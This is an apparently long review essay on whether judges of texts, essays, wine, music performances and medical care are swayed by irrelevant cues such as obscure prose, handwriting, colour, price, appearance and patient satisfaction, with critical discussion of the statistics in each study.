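In *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige* (1980), J. Scott Armstrong drew on the Dr. Fox lecture to propose that an unintelligible message makes its author seem more competent if it comes from a legitimate source and concerns the recipient's own field. He first compared ten management journals and found that the more prestigious ones tended to be harder to read, with a correlation of about 0.7. This is weak evidence, because prestigious journals may publish more complicated research. He therefore varied the readability of four passages from management journals while keeping their content the same. The 32 faculty members who read them rated the research as more competent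 when the passage was harder to read.

Daniel Oppenheimer's 2006 paper, *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, found that needless complexity lowers readers' opinion of an author. In one experiment, he replaced words in graduate school application essays with their longest synonyms in a thesaurus. Students were less willing to admit applicants whose essays had the longer words. A thesaurus often supplies a word that doesn't quite fit, so the students may have been penalising clumsiness. To address this, Oppenheimer took a dissertation abstract full of long words and replaced them with shorter ones, and readers then thought the author more intelligent.

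Differences in the readers and the questions could explain why the two studies disagree. Armstrong's readers were academics judging research in their own field, where difficult prose is normal and may suggest that the author belongs. Oppenheimer's were students, many of them judging essays that had no need to be difficult. Armstrong also asked how competent the research was, while Oppenheimer asked how intelligent the author was.

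We think the most plausible explanation is that readers' reactions depend on what they blame for the difficulty. The author gets credit for mastering the subject if the text seems hard because the subject is hard or the reader knows too little, but loses credit if it seems hard because the author chose to write that way. Another of Oppenheimer's experiments shows that blame matters. When the print was faint because the printer was low on toner, readers could see that the author was not responsible, and they overcorrected by rating the author as more intelligent.

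This remains a guess, because neither researcher varied what readers blamed for the difficulty. A direct test would give everyone the same difficult passage and tell half of them that a plain version exists. Armstrong's experiment had only 32 readers, so his result may also be partly luck, and the two findings may conflict less than they seem to.

The physicist Alan Sokal's hoax fits Armstrong's hypothesis. Eriksson recounts that Sokal sent a deliberately obscure and nonsensical article to the journal *Social Text*, which published it in 1996. But the hoax, like the original Dr. Fox lecture, lacked a comparison. Nobody submitted a clear version, so we can't tell whether the obscurity helped or the editors just liked having a physicist on their side.

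### Sentences that mean nothing

All these texts had at least some content. In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) studied a kind of bullshit that sounds deep but has no content. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt had used "bullshit" for speech meant to impress without concern for whether it is true.

Pennycook and colleagues took their sentences from two websites that generate them automatically. One shuffles words from the tweets of Deepak Chopra, a bestselling author on spirituality and alternative medicine, and the other uses its creator's own list of profound-sounding words. The resulting sentences, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", are grammatical, but no one composed them to mean anything. In the first of four studies, 279 Canadian undergraduates rated ten such sentences from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very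 profound), with 2 meaning "somewhat profound" and 3 "fairly profound". The average rating was 2.6, and 27% of the students had an average rating above 3. The researchers concluded that most students had failed to notice that the sentences were meaningless.

The scale encourages this conclusion, since four of its five answers rate a sentence as at least somewhat profound, and someone who answered at random would average 3. But people did use the lowest answer when a sentence didn't sound deep. In the third study, statements such as "Newborn babies require constant attention" averaged 1.44, while the meaningless sentences, together with some of Chopra's vaguer tweets, averaged 2.72. The instructions may have mattered more than the scale. Pennycook and colleagues asked students to think about what each sentence might mean, and told them only that the sentences came from "relevant websites".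 They acknowledge that people may assume that a statement in a psychology study has a meaning, and may even take vagueness as a sign that the meaning is too deep to put plainly.

People could also tell meaningful sentences from meaningless ones to some extent. In the two studies that compared them, familiar kinds of motivational quotation, such as "A wet person does not fear the rain", averaged 3.05 against 2.72 for the meaningless sentences (third study) and 3.13 against 2.29 (fourth study). From the published spreads, we estimate that about 64% of people in the third study and 85% in the fourth rated the quotations higher on average. But the quotations were also plainer in style, so some people may have preferred the plain wording without noticing that the other sentences were empty.

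### Who finds them profound?

Pennycook and colleagues were mainly interested in how people differ. Those who gave the empty sentences higher ratings tended to do worse on reasoning tests and to hold more beliefs that conflict with science:

| Trait | Correlation with ratings of empty sentences | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obvious but wrong answers (Cognitive Reflection Test) | −0.33 | 1 |
| Vocabulary | −0.37 | 1 |
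| Religious belief | 0.27 | 1 |
| Trust in one's own intuition | 0.30 | 2 |
| Belief in the paranormal | 0.35 | 2 |
| Belief in alternative medicine | 0.24 | 4 |
| Belief in conspiracy theories | 0.17 | 4 |

(The figures from the second study also include ratings of Chopra's tweets.)

These correlations may arise because reflective people are better at spotting nonsense, or because they are harder to impress in general. To separate the two explanations, Pennycook and colleagues subtracted each person's average rating for the empty sentences from their average for the motivational quotations. Someone equally unimpressed by everything would score zero, while someone who spots nonsense would score high.

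Reasoning ability correlated with this difference at 0.23 in the third study but only at 0.10, which was not significant, in the fourth. The pooled correlation is about 0.14 (95% confidence interval roughly 0.04 to 0.25). So reflective people are probably somewhat better at spotting nonsense, but much of the original correlation seems to come from their giving low ratings in general. The links with conspiracy theories and alternative medicine disappeared on this measure. Pennycook and colleagues add that the difference is a rough measure because the quotations and the empty sentences were not closely matched.

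### What if readers find a meaning?

Craig Dalton objected in a 2016 commentary that a randomly produced sentence can still mean something to a reader. Someone could take "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" to mean that a person at peace with herself is less troubled by events, and find the thought helpful. Religious traditions use riddles in a similar way. Pennycook and colleagues replied that a statement is bullshit because of how it was produced, and that any meaning a reader finds in it comes from the reader.

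Both can be right, because they are talking about different qualities. If the rating measures how much a sentence makes someone think, a reader who finds it profound is reporting her own experience. But she is mistaken if the rating measures the insight of whoever produced the sentence, because a program shuffled the words.

People can read personal meaning into vague statements. In 1949 Bertram Forer gave his psychology students a personality test. A week later he gave them all the same 13 statements from a newsstand astrology book, presented as their individual results. Every student accepted at least eight of the statements as accurate, and all rated the test good or perfect. Many of the statements probably were true of them, since a remark like "You have a great need for other people to like and admire you" fits most people. But the students wrongly credited the test with discovering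 something about them in particular.

### Corporate jargon

People who scoff at spiritual language may be impressed by the language of their own workplace. In *The Corporate Bullshit Receptivity Scale*, Littrell (2026) asked working adults in the United States and Canada how much "business savvy" various statements expressed. Some were quotations from business leaders, and an algorithm had assembled the others from buzzwords. The paper's four studies involved 1,018 people.

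Six of the real statements were virtually indistinguishable from the generated ones, according to Chuniversiteit's *Corporate bullshit considered harmful*. After Littrell left these out, people's ratings of real and generated statements differed significantly. Leaving them out was a sensible way to build a scale, but it removed the hardest cases, so the remaining difference overstates how well employees can tell sense from nonsense at work.

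People who saw more business savvy in the generated statements scored lower on analytic thinking and fluid intelligence. They found company mission statements more inspiring and were more likely to see their supervisors as charismatic. They also did worse on tests that asked how to handle problems at work. A general liking for business language did not explain this. In a repetition with a shorter scale, quoted in Insurance Business' *'Corporate Bull----'*, people who rated the real statements higher made better decisions, while those who rated the generated ones higher made worse decisions.

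The subtitle of that article, that jargon-heavy cultures weaken workplace judgment, goes beyond the evidence. Littrell compared people, not workplaces, and weaker reasoning could make someone both easier to impress and worse at the decision tests. Those tests also used imaginary problems, which don't measure how well someone does a job. As with job interviews, sales figures would be the better test. Littrell told Kara-Yakoubian (2026), in *New study finds link between receptivity to "corporate bullshit" and weaker leadership*, that he next wants to compare scores on his scale with sales figures and supervisors' performance ratings in particular companies. He warns employers not to use the scale in hiring yet.

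## Are trained judges of essays and wine less easily swayed?

Most of the people impressed by jargon and empty sentences were students or online volunteers, who had little training in judging such texts and nothing to lose by being wrong. Neuroscience experts resisted irrelevant brain science, so expertise can protect judges who are able to check the added material. Essay markers and wine judges are a harder test of whether expertise protects judges. They are trained, and their verdicts help decide university places and medals, but no fact settles whether an essay deserves a 4 or a 5.

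### Essay length

In March 2005 the SAT, an American university entrance test, added a 25-minute essay, which two graders each scored from 1 to 6. Les Perelman, a director of undergraduate writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Connecticut Public (2005) that he could score sample essays before reading them, because essays of a given length always had the same score.

Perelman then looked at all the graded samples that the College Board, which runs the test, had made public: 15 in a booklet for high schools, 23 on its website and 16 that it used to train graders. He said that anyone who graded them by length alone would be right over 90% of the time (Winerip, 2005, *SAT Essay Test Rewards Length and Ignores Errors*).

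The sample essays probably exaggerate the link between length and score. The College Board published them to show what each score looks like, so they may include more very good and very bad essays than a normal batch. A wider spread of scores strengthens a correlation, just as a narrower spread weakens it among people a firm has already hired. Suppose length and score correlate at 0.65 in a normal batch, where scores have a standard deviation of one point. If a set had equal numbers of essays at each of the six scores, the standard deviation would be 1.7 points and the correlation would rise to 0.83.

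A correlation of 0.65 between word count and essay score is realistic, since other studies found correlations averaging in the 0.60s. At 0.65, the longer of two essays gets the higher score about 73% of the time.

Even a link this strong doesn't prove that graders are biased, because students who write fluently and have plenty to say will usually write more in 25 minutes. In the lens model, if the best possible prediction of quality from the cues has an accuracy of 0.9, a correlation of 0.65 between length and scores would be fair if length correlated with true quality at about 0.59. To check this, researchers would need an independent measure of how well the students write, such as work they had time to revise.

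Perelman also feared that the test was teaching students terrible writing habits. If they learn to pad their essays, as Ben's students did, length will become a worse guide to quality.

### The same essay in neat and poor handwriting

Since the 1920s, researchers have tested how handwriting affects essay scores by changing the handwriting but not the content. In 1927 James asked teachers to score four average compositions by high school students, two in good handwriting and two in poor. Two months later the teachers scored them again with the good and poor handwriting swapped. The versions in good handwriting scored about nine points higher.

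*It Is More Than Just the Message* (Graham, Harris and Hebert, 2011) pooled 17 papers on handwriting, spelling, grammar and typed print. In nearly all the experiments, markers received different versions of the same student's text.

| Change to the essay | Number of comparisons | Effect on score, in standard deviations (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Poor instead of neat handwriting, school students' work | 5 | −1.03 (−1.29 to −0.76) |
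| Poor instead of neat handwriting, college students' work | 4 | −0.39 (−0.75 to −0.04) |
| More grammar errors | 5 | −0.56 (−0.77 to −0.36) |
| Spelling errors | 5 | −0.38 (−0.56 to −0.20) |
| Typed instead of handwritten | 7 | −0.48 (−0.64 to −0.32) |

The average effect of handwriting overall was −0.76. Although the poor handwriting was readable, and researchers could have made it much worse, it would move an average school essay down to about the 15th percentile.

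Spelling and grammar are part of the substance if a test measures how well someone writes. But a history student who misspells "parliament" may still understand its powers, and in seven of the ten comparisons on spelling and grammar, the markers were supposed to judge only the content.

The result for typed essays is surprising, because print is easier to read than handwriting and people tend to prefer what they can process easily. Graham and colleagues describe an unpublished 1990 study in which markers said they sympathised more with the writers of handwritten essays, gave them the benefit of the doubt and mentally filled in gaps. They expected typed essays to be polished and penalised them when they weren't, so a judge's expectations can outweigh ease of reading.

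Ordinary training did not remove the penalty for typed essays. In six of the seven comparisons of typed and handwritten essays, trained markers scored the typed versions 0.24 to 0.83 standard deviations lower. The untrained markers in the remaining comparison scored them 0.27 lower. We know less about whether training reduces the influence of handwriting, because none of the markers in the handwriting experiments had learned a scoring method, though experienced teachers marked the essays in more than half of them.

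Training aimed at the bias itself seems more promising. Russell and Tao (2004), in *The Influence of Computer-Print on Rater Scores*, first gave teachers three hours of ordinary training in how to use a scoring guide. In a second experiment, they added a session about the effect of typed print. Markers discussed earlier research, practised on essays in different formats, and learned to count errors mentally and consider what was influencing them before choosing a score. The score difference between typed and handwritten essays then almost disappeared, at −0.03. But similar training in an earlier experiment reduced the gap by only about a quarter, so this result may not be typical.

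### Knowing who wrote the essay

Markers can also react to the student instead of the work, as the men in Landy and Sigall's experiment did when they thought an attractive woman had written an essay. *Bias in grading* (Malouff and Thorsteinsson, 2016) pooled 20 experiments in which 1,935 graders received irrelevant information about a student, such as ethnic background, educational difficulties, looks or poor earlier performance.

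The average bias was 0.36 standard deviations, enough to move a piece of work from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. The bias did not differ significantly between primary school and university work, and no kind of information had a significantly larger effect than the others. Anonymous marking would prevent this bias, but not bias against poor handwriting.

The two problems can also reinforce each other. Graham and colleagues include a 1979 experiment by Chase, who gave markers high or low expectations of a student before they read an answer. Those with high expectations marked more generously, especially when the handwriting was poor. Markers seem to rely more on what they already believe when the work is hard to judge.

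### When a wine judge disagrees with himself

The errors described so far are biases, which push scores in a consistent direction. Poor handwriting, for example, lowers scores from most markers. Judges may also be noisy, giving the same performance different scores on different occasions for no consistent reason. In the lens model equation, noise lowers consistency (R<sub>s</sub>), while giving a cue the wrong weight lowers matching (G).

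*An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) measured how consistently judges at the California State Fair scored the same wine. Panels of four experts tasted 30 wines at a time, including three glasses poured from the same bottle. The study tested 65 to 70 judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Only about 10% kept their scores for the identical glasses within one medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked.

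The judges were more consistent than they would have been by guessing. If a judge gave each of the three glasses no medal, a bronze, a silver or a gold at random, with equal chances, all three would get the same result 6% of the time, which is close to Hodgson's 10%. But the best and worst results would be at least two steps apart, as bronze and gold are, 66% of the time. Real judges rarely varied that much. The Los Angeles Times (2009) reported that the scores of the remaining 80% varied within a narrower range.

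Hodgson's later results count against the idea that a few judges are better than the rest and that competitions could keep them and drop the others. In a passage of The Observer quoted in Improbable Research's *Judging and whining about the judging of wine* (2013), he said that judges who were consistent one year were ordinary the next. Many of the consistent judges had probably just been lucky.

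Noise limits how accurate a judge can be. If his scores for the same wines correlate at only 0.5 from one tasting to the next, their correlation with quality, however we define it, can't exceed √0.5, or about 0.71. He would then pick the better of two wines at most 75% of the time.

Adding judges reduces noise but does nothing about a bias they share. If each judge's scores for the same wine vary with a standard deviation of s, and some cue adds b points to every judge's score, the typical error of the average score from n judges is

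√(b² + s²/n)

Suppose a heavy bottle adds 2 points to every judge's score and s, the typical size of each judge's random error, is 4 points. The typical total error is 4.5 points with one judge, 2.8 with four and 2.0 with a hundred. No panel can get below 2, even though a hundred judges would seem very reliable because their average would barely change from one tasting to the next. Similarly, having two graders mark each essay doesn't remove the bias against untidy handwriting if both dislike it.

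### The colour of wine

Hodgson's identical glasses can reveal noise but not bias, because no cue differed between them. In *The Color of Odors* (2001), Morrot, Brochet and Dubourdieu looked for bias by changing a wine's colour without changing its smell. They had noticed that experts mostly describe red wines as smelling of dark or red things, and white wines as smelling of pale or yellow ones.

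Researchers gave 54 students of winemaking a red and a white Bordeaux to describe, and the students used the usual words for each. In a second tasting, the students compared the white wine with the same wine coloured with an odourless red dye, and they described the dyed wine in words usually used for red wine.

The method can't show that experts are unable to tell red wine from white, though people often retell the experiment as proof of this. In the second tasting, the students had to assign each word to one of the two glasses. Both contained the same wine, so only colour gave them a reason to choose one over the other. A student who thought neither glass smelled of blackcurrant still had to pick one. *How to transform the odor of a white wine*, a 2022 conference paper, also criticises this forced choice and uses ratings instead.

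A 2019 experiment by Wang, described in International Wine Challenge's *Fake rosé news*, is better evidence that colour misleads trained tasters. Experienced tasters tried a white wine, a rosé, and the same white wine dyed to look like rosé. They judged the dyed wine to be more like the rosé than like the white, although the white matched it exactly in smell and flavour. They also found red fruit in the dyed wine.

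Colour is normally an excellent guide to how a wine will smell, because almost nobody dyes white wine. In Funder's terms, the tasters' error in the experiment need not be a mistake in ordinary life. Experience might also make someone easier to fool, because a person who has smelled a thousand red wines has learned what to expect from a red one.

### Price

Price is a more doubtful cue. *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) analysed more than 6,000 tastings of wines priced from $1.65 to $150, by over 500 people who did not know the prices. On average, people liked the expensive wines slightly less. Tasters with wine training did not show this pattern and may have slightly preferred the expensive wines.

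Training seems to bring a taster's preferences closer to market prices, but this doesn't prove that trained tasters perceive quality better. Experts' reviews help set prices, and training may teach people to enjoy what experts recommend.

Telling people a wine's price changes how pleasant they say it tastes. Plassmann, O'Doherty and colleagues (2008), in *Marketing actions can modulate neural representations of experienced pleasantness*, scanned people's brains while they tasted wines labelled with different prices. The tasters believed the wines were all different, but some were the same wine, including one labelled $90 on some tastings and $10 on others. People said the wine tasted more pleasant at the higher price, and a brain area that researchers associate with experienced pleasure was more active. Without any prices, they liked the $5 wine best, according to Science 2.0's *Neuroscience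 and marketing*.

Marginal Revolution's *Wining about Neuroeconomics* (2008) asked why the researchers needed scans when they could ask people which wine they liked. The scans help answer the objection that people enjoyed the wines equally but felt they ought to praise the expensive one. They don't settle it, because activity in this area may not always reflect pleasure in the taste.

Caltech's *Wine study shows price influences perception* defends the drinkers because price and quality are correlated and it is natural to take price into account. Goldstein's results weaken this defence. Higher prices may predict greater enjoyment for trained tasters, but they didn't for the average drinker in his sample, so an ordinary customer has little reason to expect more pleasure from a $90 bottle.

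Whether the price effect is a bias depends on what the rating is for. A diner who enjoys her wine more because it was expensive has still enjoyed it, but a competition judge swayed in the same way would be rewarding price, which is a good reason to hide prices from judges. Plassmann's experiment didn't compare trained and untrained drinkers, so it can't show how far training would protect a judge from this effect.

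### Music contests in silence

Wine judges can taste without seeing the label, but jurors at a music competition usually watch the performers. Most people assume the jurors go by the sound. Tsay (2013), in *Sight over sound in the judgment of music performance*, tested this assumption by asking people to identify the winners of ten international competitions from six-second clips of the top three finalists. In one experiment, which paid people for correct answers, they could choose the kind of clip they judged from, and 58.5% chose sound alone.

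They would have done better with silent video. In the experiments below, different groups received different kinds of clip. Random guesses would be right 33% of the time.

| Participants | Silent video | Sound alone | Video with sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with little experience of classical music (Tsay) | 46.4% | 28.8% | 35.4% |
| Professional musicians (Tsay) | 47.0% | 25.7% | 29.5% |
| Repetition with nine of the ten sets of clips (Mehr and colleagues) | 38.7% | 29.7% | 36.4% |

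Professional musicians did no better than novices with any kind of clip. In another experiment, Tsay reduced the videos to moving outlines, and people still picked the winner 48.8% of the time. When she asked other people which performer looked most passionate in the silent clips, they chose the winner 59.6% of the time.

Tsay doesn't think this makes the original juries superficial. She told WGBH's *How to win that music competition* (2013) that sight conveys passion, involvement and creativity, and that these are part of a high-quality performance. If she is right, the jurors were responding to visible substance, though they gave movement too much weight if their task was to reward the sound. To measure how much sight affected their choices, a study would need another criterion, such as the opinions of experts who only heard the full performances.

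Oddly, professionals given only the sound picked the winner about a quarter of the time, when guessing would have been right a third of the time. Something they heard in the clips must have pointed them to the losers. Six seconds can easily be unrepresentative of a whole programme, and every participant judged the same ten competitions. Adding more participants makes the result for those clips more precise but doesn't show that it holds for others.

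Later studies with other clips gave mixed results, which fits this concern. Vogt and colleagues found the same advantage for silent video among violinists, but it disappeared when Mehr and colleagues used new clips. In *Sound judgment*, an attempt to repeat the effect, 69 people beat chance only when they heard the performance without seeing it. Tsay extended her finding to ensembles in 2014. But according to Vogt and colleagues, when Wilbiks and Yi showed her silent clips to 96 people with no musical expertise, only 35.0% of their choices were correct.

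These findings are compatible if looks matter mainly in close contests, as The Conversation also suggested. Chiba, Ozaki and colleagues (2023) tested this with pairs of pianists and pairs of players of the Tsugaru shamisen, a Japanese folk instrument. They predicted that silent video would be the better guide when performers were close in quality, and that sound would be better when the gap was large. The size of the gap mattered for both instruments, but silent video was clearly better only for evenly matched pianists, and sound was clearly better only for unevenly matched shamisen players.

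Tsay's own comparison of orchestras is harder to explain this way. People had to tell one of the world's top ten orchestras from a regional or university one, and the large gap in quality should have made sound more useful than video. They were right 64.3% of the time with silent video and 53.0% with sound, compared with 50% for guessing. However, silent video can show a grander hall or more expensive camerawork, so viewers may have used these cues to pick the famous orchestra without judging how it played.

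People rate performances higher when they can see as well as hear them. Vogt and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 15 studies with 1,298 participants in which the difference was 0.51 standard deviations.

### What expertise does improve

Expertise most clearly helps people perceive differences that novices miss. *Action and familiarity effects* describes an experiment in which a pianist played with minimal, natural or exaggerated gestures. Musically trained participants could tell these performances apart from the sound alone, while untrained ones needed the video. In Vogt's study, professional violinists and violists were better at picking the winner from sound than people who had never played either instrument. Only six professionals took part, but the finding is plausible, since general musical sophistication did not help in the same way.

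If expertise is that narrow, Tsay's professional musicians may have been the wrong experts for many of her clips, most of which showed pianists. Samma, Honda and Fujii (2025), in *Sight-over-sound effect depends on interaction between evaluators' musical experience and auditory-visual integration*, compared different kinds of musician. They asked 301 people to pick the most successful of three Japanese school brass bands. Musicians who were not from brass bands chose correctly 49.5% of the time from silent video, well above the 33% expected from guessing. Brass band musicians did no better than guessing from silent video, so they may have been less inclined to go by looks, but they did no better than guessing from sound either.

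These findings suggest that judges can learn to notice more without learning to weigh what they notice any better. Practice with the material improves perception, but correcting a bias also requires knowing it exists, and judges rarely discover their biases through ordinary work. A teacher who marks down untidy essays never sees the score she would have given a neat copy, and a wine judge doesn't normally learn that three of his glasses came from the same bottle.

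## Do satisfied patients receive better care?

Patients often can't judge the aspects of care that matter most to them. They can tell whether the doctor was polite, how long they waited and whether they understood the explanation, but usually not whether the diagnosis was right or whether another treatment would have worked better. Getting well doesn't prove that the treatment worked, either. Most respiratory infections are viral, so antibiotics don't help, but a patient who takes them for a cold and recovers within a week may credit the pills.

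Patient surveys ask about both experience and satisfaction. Questions about experience ask what happened, such as whether the appointment started on time. Questions about satisfaction ask how good the care was, and the answers probably reflect patients' expectations more than the quality of care, according to *Let Us Take It into Our Own Hands*. Many questions mix the two. For example, the standard American survey asks how often doctors explained things in a way that was easy to understand, so patients have to both recall the explanations and judge how clear they were.

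A patient's report that her appointment started late is good evidence that it did, but it is less clear whether her overall rating is evidence of how good her medical treatment was. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) cites a 2006 study by Chang and colleagues, which found no association between vulnerable older patients' ratings and the technical quality of their care, meaning whether it met medical standards. *Evaluating Primary Health Care Performance from User Perspective in China* reviews work showing that patients' views of their doctors' technical skill in China correlate only weakly with measures from medical records. These results suggest that ratings are a poor guide to the quality of treatment, but not that patients prefer bad treatment.

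### Higher death rates among satisfied patients

Fenton and colleagues found more alarming results in their own study of 51,946 adults who took part in a national American survey between 2000 and 2007. Participants reported how often their doctors had listened carefully, explained things clearly, shown respect and spent enough time with them, and rated their health care overall from 0 to 10. The researchers averaged the five answers and divided people into four groups by satisfaction. They then compared what happened to each group afterwards, allowing for differences in age, income, insurance, health and earlier use of care.

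| Outcome | Most satisfied group compared with least satisfied (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Odds of an emergency department visit in the next year | −8% (−16% to 0%) |
| Odds of a hospital admission in the next year | +12% (2% to 23%) |
| Total health spending in the next year | +8.8% (1.6% to 16.6%) |
| Spending on prescription drugs in the next year | +9.1% (2.3% to 16.4%) |
| Risk of death | +26% (5% to 53%) |

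The researchers had mortality data for 36,428 people, 3.8% of whom died during an average follow-up of 3.9 years. A 26% higher risk therefore means roughly one extra death per 100 people over that time. The two middle groups died at about the same rate as the least satisfied, so the risk did not rise steadily with satisfaction.

Fenton and colleagues suggest that overtreatment might explain the deaths. Doctors who give patients the tests and drugs they ask for may please them while exposing them to side effects. Earlier research on Medicare, the federal insurance programme that covers older Americans, fits this explanation. In regions that treated patients more intensively, patients were more satisfied with some aspects of their care, but the quality of care was no better and more of them died.

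Illness could also explain the link, if very sick people rely on their doctors, appreciate them more and die sooner. But when Fenton and colleagues left out the sickest patients, the extra risk of death rose to 44%. The most satisfied patients also reported better health than the others, which is the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues (2019), in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample*, a follow-up by much of the same team, added more years of the same survey. It covered 92,952 people, 907 of whom died within two years. The researchers adjusted for health in stages:

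| What the comparison allows for | Odds of death, most satisfied relative to least satisfied (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Age, sex, income and other social factors | 0.91 (0.73 to 1.14) |
| Also how healthy patients said they were | 1.57 (1.25 to 1.98) |
| Also smoking, chronic diseases and use of care | 1.59 (1.26 to 2.02) |

Satisfied patients died more often than other people who described their health in the same way, but not more often than other people of the same age and background. Jerant and colleagues take this as evidence against the illness explanation, because if illness explained the link, adjusting for health should have weakened it instead of creating it.

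But the adjustment may itself have created the link, because patients' moods can affect both what they say about their health and what they say about their doctors. Suppose that reported health R is true health H plus mood M, and that satisfaction S is quality of care Q plus the same mood M. If H, M and Q are unrelated, normally distributed and equally variable, the best estimate of a patient's true health from her two answers is

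(2R − S)/3

with everything measured from its average. Between two patients who report the same health, the more satisfied one is then likely to be sicker, because cheerfulness accounts for more of her answer. She would be more likely to die even if her doctor treated her perfectly.

The surveys give this idea some support. In the 2012 study, each extra ten points on a mental health scale raised the odds of being in the most satisfied group by 53%. But adjusting for hospital stays and chronic diseases, which depend less on mood, did not weaken the link. A proper test would need to adjust for health using medical examinations instead of patients' own descriptions.

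The follow-up found the link only in women. Jerant and colleagues had not predicted this difference and found it while testing several characteristics, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, anyone who attributes the link to overtreatment has to explain why men are not harmed. The researchers suggest that women may receive more useless care because they use more health care overall, but they call this speculative.

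### Better results at better-rated hospitals

Several hospital studies found better results where patients were more satisfied. Boulding and colleagues linked higher satisfaction with inpatient care and discharge planning to a lower risk of returning to hospital within 30 days (summarised in *Elements of patient satisfaction*). Tsai and colleagues found that Medicare spent $2,698 less per patient on major surgery at hospitals with higher ratings, partly because fewer patients were readmitted (reported in *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings*). A lung cancer study found lower mortality among White, Hispanic and Asian patients who reported better experiences with specialists (described in *Racial and ethnic disparities in self-reported general and mental health status*).

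These findings and Fenton's can both be true, partly because some of what patients observe in a hospital is part of their treatment. A patient who goes home without understanding which pills to take is more likely to return to the hospital, so when she gives its explanation a low score, she is rating the substance of her care.

Patients also notice when treatment goes badly. In *Organization and Quality of Emergency Thoracic Surgical Care in Multidisciplinary Hospitals* (2026), a study of 255 patients in Almaty, Kazakhstan, those with complications had 89% lower odds of giving a higher satisfaction rating. This would make ratings track results even if patients could not judge a surgeon's skill. Results and skill can differ because complications can follow excellent surgery.

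A hospital's score also averages the answers of many patients, so differences in mood largely cancel out. Fenton and Jerant compared individual patients, so mood could still affect their results. A well-run hospital may therefore have happier and healthier patients than a badly run one, even if the happiest patients within each hospital get no better care than the rest.

Differences in how sick patients are may exaggerate the hospital results, however. *Mortality risk and patient experience* examined 17,509 survey responses from five Michigan hospitals and found that patients at high risk of dying were less likely to give top scores. A hospital that admits more of these patients could get lower ratings and have more deaths even if its care were just as good. Good studies try to adjust for this, but they can only adjust for the differences they measure.

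### When a doctor says no

Fenton's explanation assumes that doctors can win approval by giving patients what they want, much as lenient teachers may win it with grades. In *Association of Clinician Denial of Patient Requests With Patient Satisfaction* (2018), Jerant, Fenton, Kravitz and others studied 1,319 visits to clinicians. Patients requested at least one thing, such as a referral, pain medication or a laboratory test, in 68% of the visits. Clinicians granted 1,441 of the 1,691 requests (85%), according to I.M. Matters (2017), a publication of the American College of Physicians.

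Patients were less satisfied when clinicians refused certain kinds of request, but the study can't show that granting those requests was bad medicine. As 2 Minute Medicine's *Clinician denial of certain patient requests linked with decreased satisfaction* points out, the researchers did not know which requests were for care of little value. A patient who needed a referral and didn't get one was right to be unhappy. The study also covered only 250 refusals, spread over seven types of request at a single centre, so the estimates for each type are imprecise.

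*Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings* directly tested whether low-value care earns approval by comparing groups of patients whose primary care doctors provided different amounts of it. Patients who received more did not give meaningfully better ratings. The groups that received the most also rated punctuality 0.45 points lower on a ten-point scale. The researchers suggest that disorganised or overwhelmed practices may order wasteful services instead of giving care that takes more time and thought.

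The two studies do not necessarily conflict. Patients may like getting a scan they asked for without caring about a routine test the doctor ordered unprompted. If most low-value care is unprompted, averages across a doctor's patients could hide the effect of granting requests. But extra care does not seem to please patients reliably. *Impact of primary care funding on patient satisfaction* notes that among Medicare patients in their last six months of life, higher spending went with lower overall satisfaction but higher satisfaction with how staff treated them.

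### Antibiotics by video

Respiratory infections are a better test, because most of these patients don't need antibiotics. *Association Between Antibiotic Prescribing for Respiratory Tract Infections and Patient Satisfaction* (Martinez, Rood and colleagues, 2018) analysed 8,437 online consultations with 85 doctors. *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice* (Kambam, Salehian and colleagues, 2024) studied 47,695 rated visits at a practice that trained its clinicians to avoid unnecessary antibiotics and explain why. The second study included only bronchitis, colds and similar infections, and excluded patients with another condition that might call for antibiotics. The Martinez figures below come from a report by HealthExec.

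| What the patient received | Martinez: share of visits | Martinez: five-star ratings | Kambam: share of visits | Kambam: five-star ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | 66.1% | 90.9% | 14.8% | 97.7% |
| Another medicine only | 15.5% | 86.0% | 62.2% | 95.6% |
| No prescription | 18.3% | 72.5% | 23.0% | 92.4% |

The share of patients giving five stars was 18 percentage points higher with an antibiotic than with no prescription in the first study, but only 5 points higher in the second. Kambam and colleagues suggest that the training may have weakened the link between antibiotics and ratings. This is less convincing when we compare odds, meaning the share of patients who gave five stars divided by the share who didn't. The odds were 3.8 times as high with an antibiotic in the first study and 3.4 times as high in the second, before any adjustment for differences between patients. Much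 of the narrowing may have happened because nearly everyone at the second practice gave five stars. Very low ratings were still far more common without a prescription, with 2.4% of those patients giving one star compared with 0.1% of those who got an antibiotic.

Nobody assigned patients to these treatments at random. Those who received antibiotics may have had worse symptoms, or doctors who prescribe freely may also be friendlier. *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?*, a study of patients with acute coughs in several countries, found that patients who received antibiotics were generally no more satisfied than those who did not. Only patients who had hoped for antibiotics were less satisfied without them.

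Clinicians in that study seemed to judge their patients' feelings poorly. Their perception of a patient's views strongly influenced whether they prescribed antibiotics, but patients who asked for antibiotics were no more likely to get them. Clinicians' guesses about which patients were satisfied were barely better than chance after accounting for the 95% satisfaction rate. Some doctors may therefore be prescribing antibiotics to please patients who would have been just as happy without them.

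Doctors can withhold antibiotics and still get good ratings. In a study of children's online consultations, reported in Healio's *Pediatricians less likely than non-pediatricians to prescribe antibiotics via telemedicine* (2019), pediatricians prescribed antibiotics less often than other doctors but received better ratings. When children got no antibiotics, the odds of a five-star rating rose by 3% for each extra six seconds of the visit, or about a third for each extra minute. Parents may have valued the doctor's explanation, but doctors who take more time may also be more pleasant in other ways.

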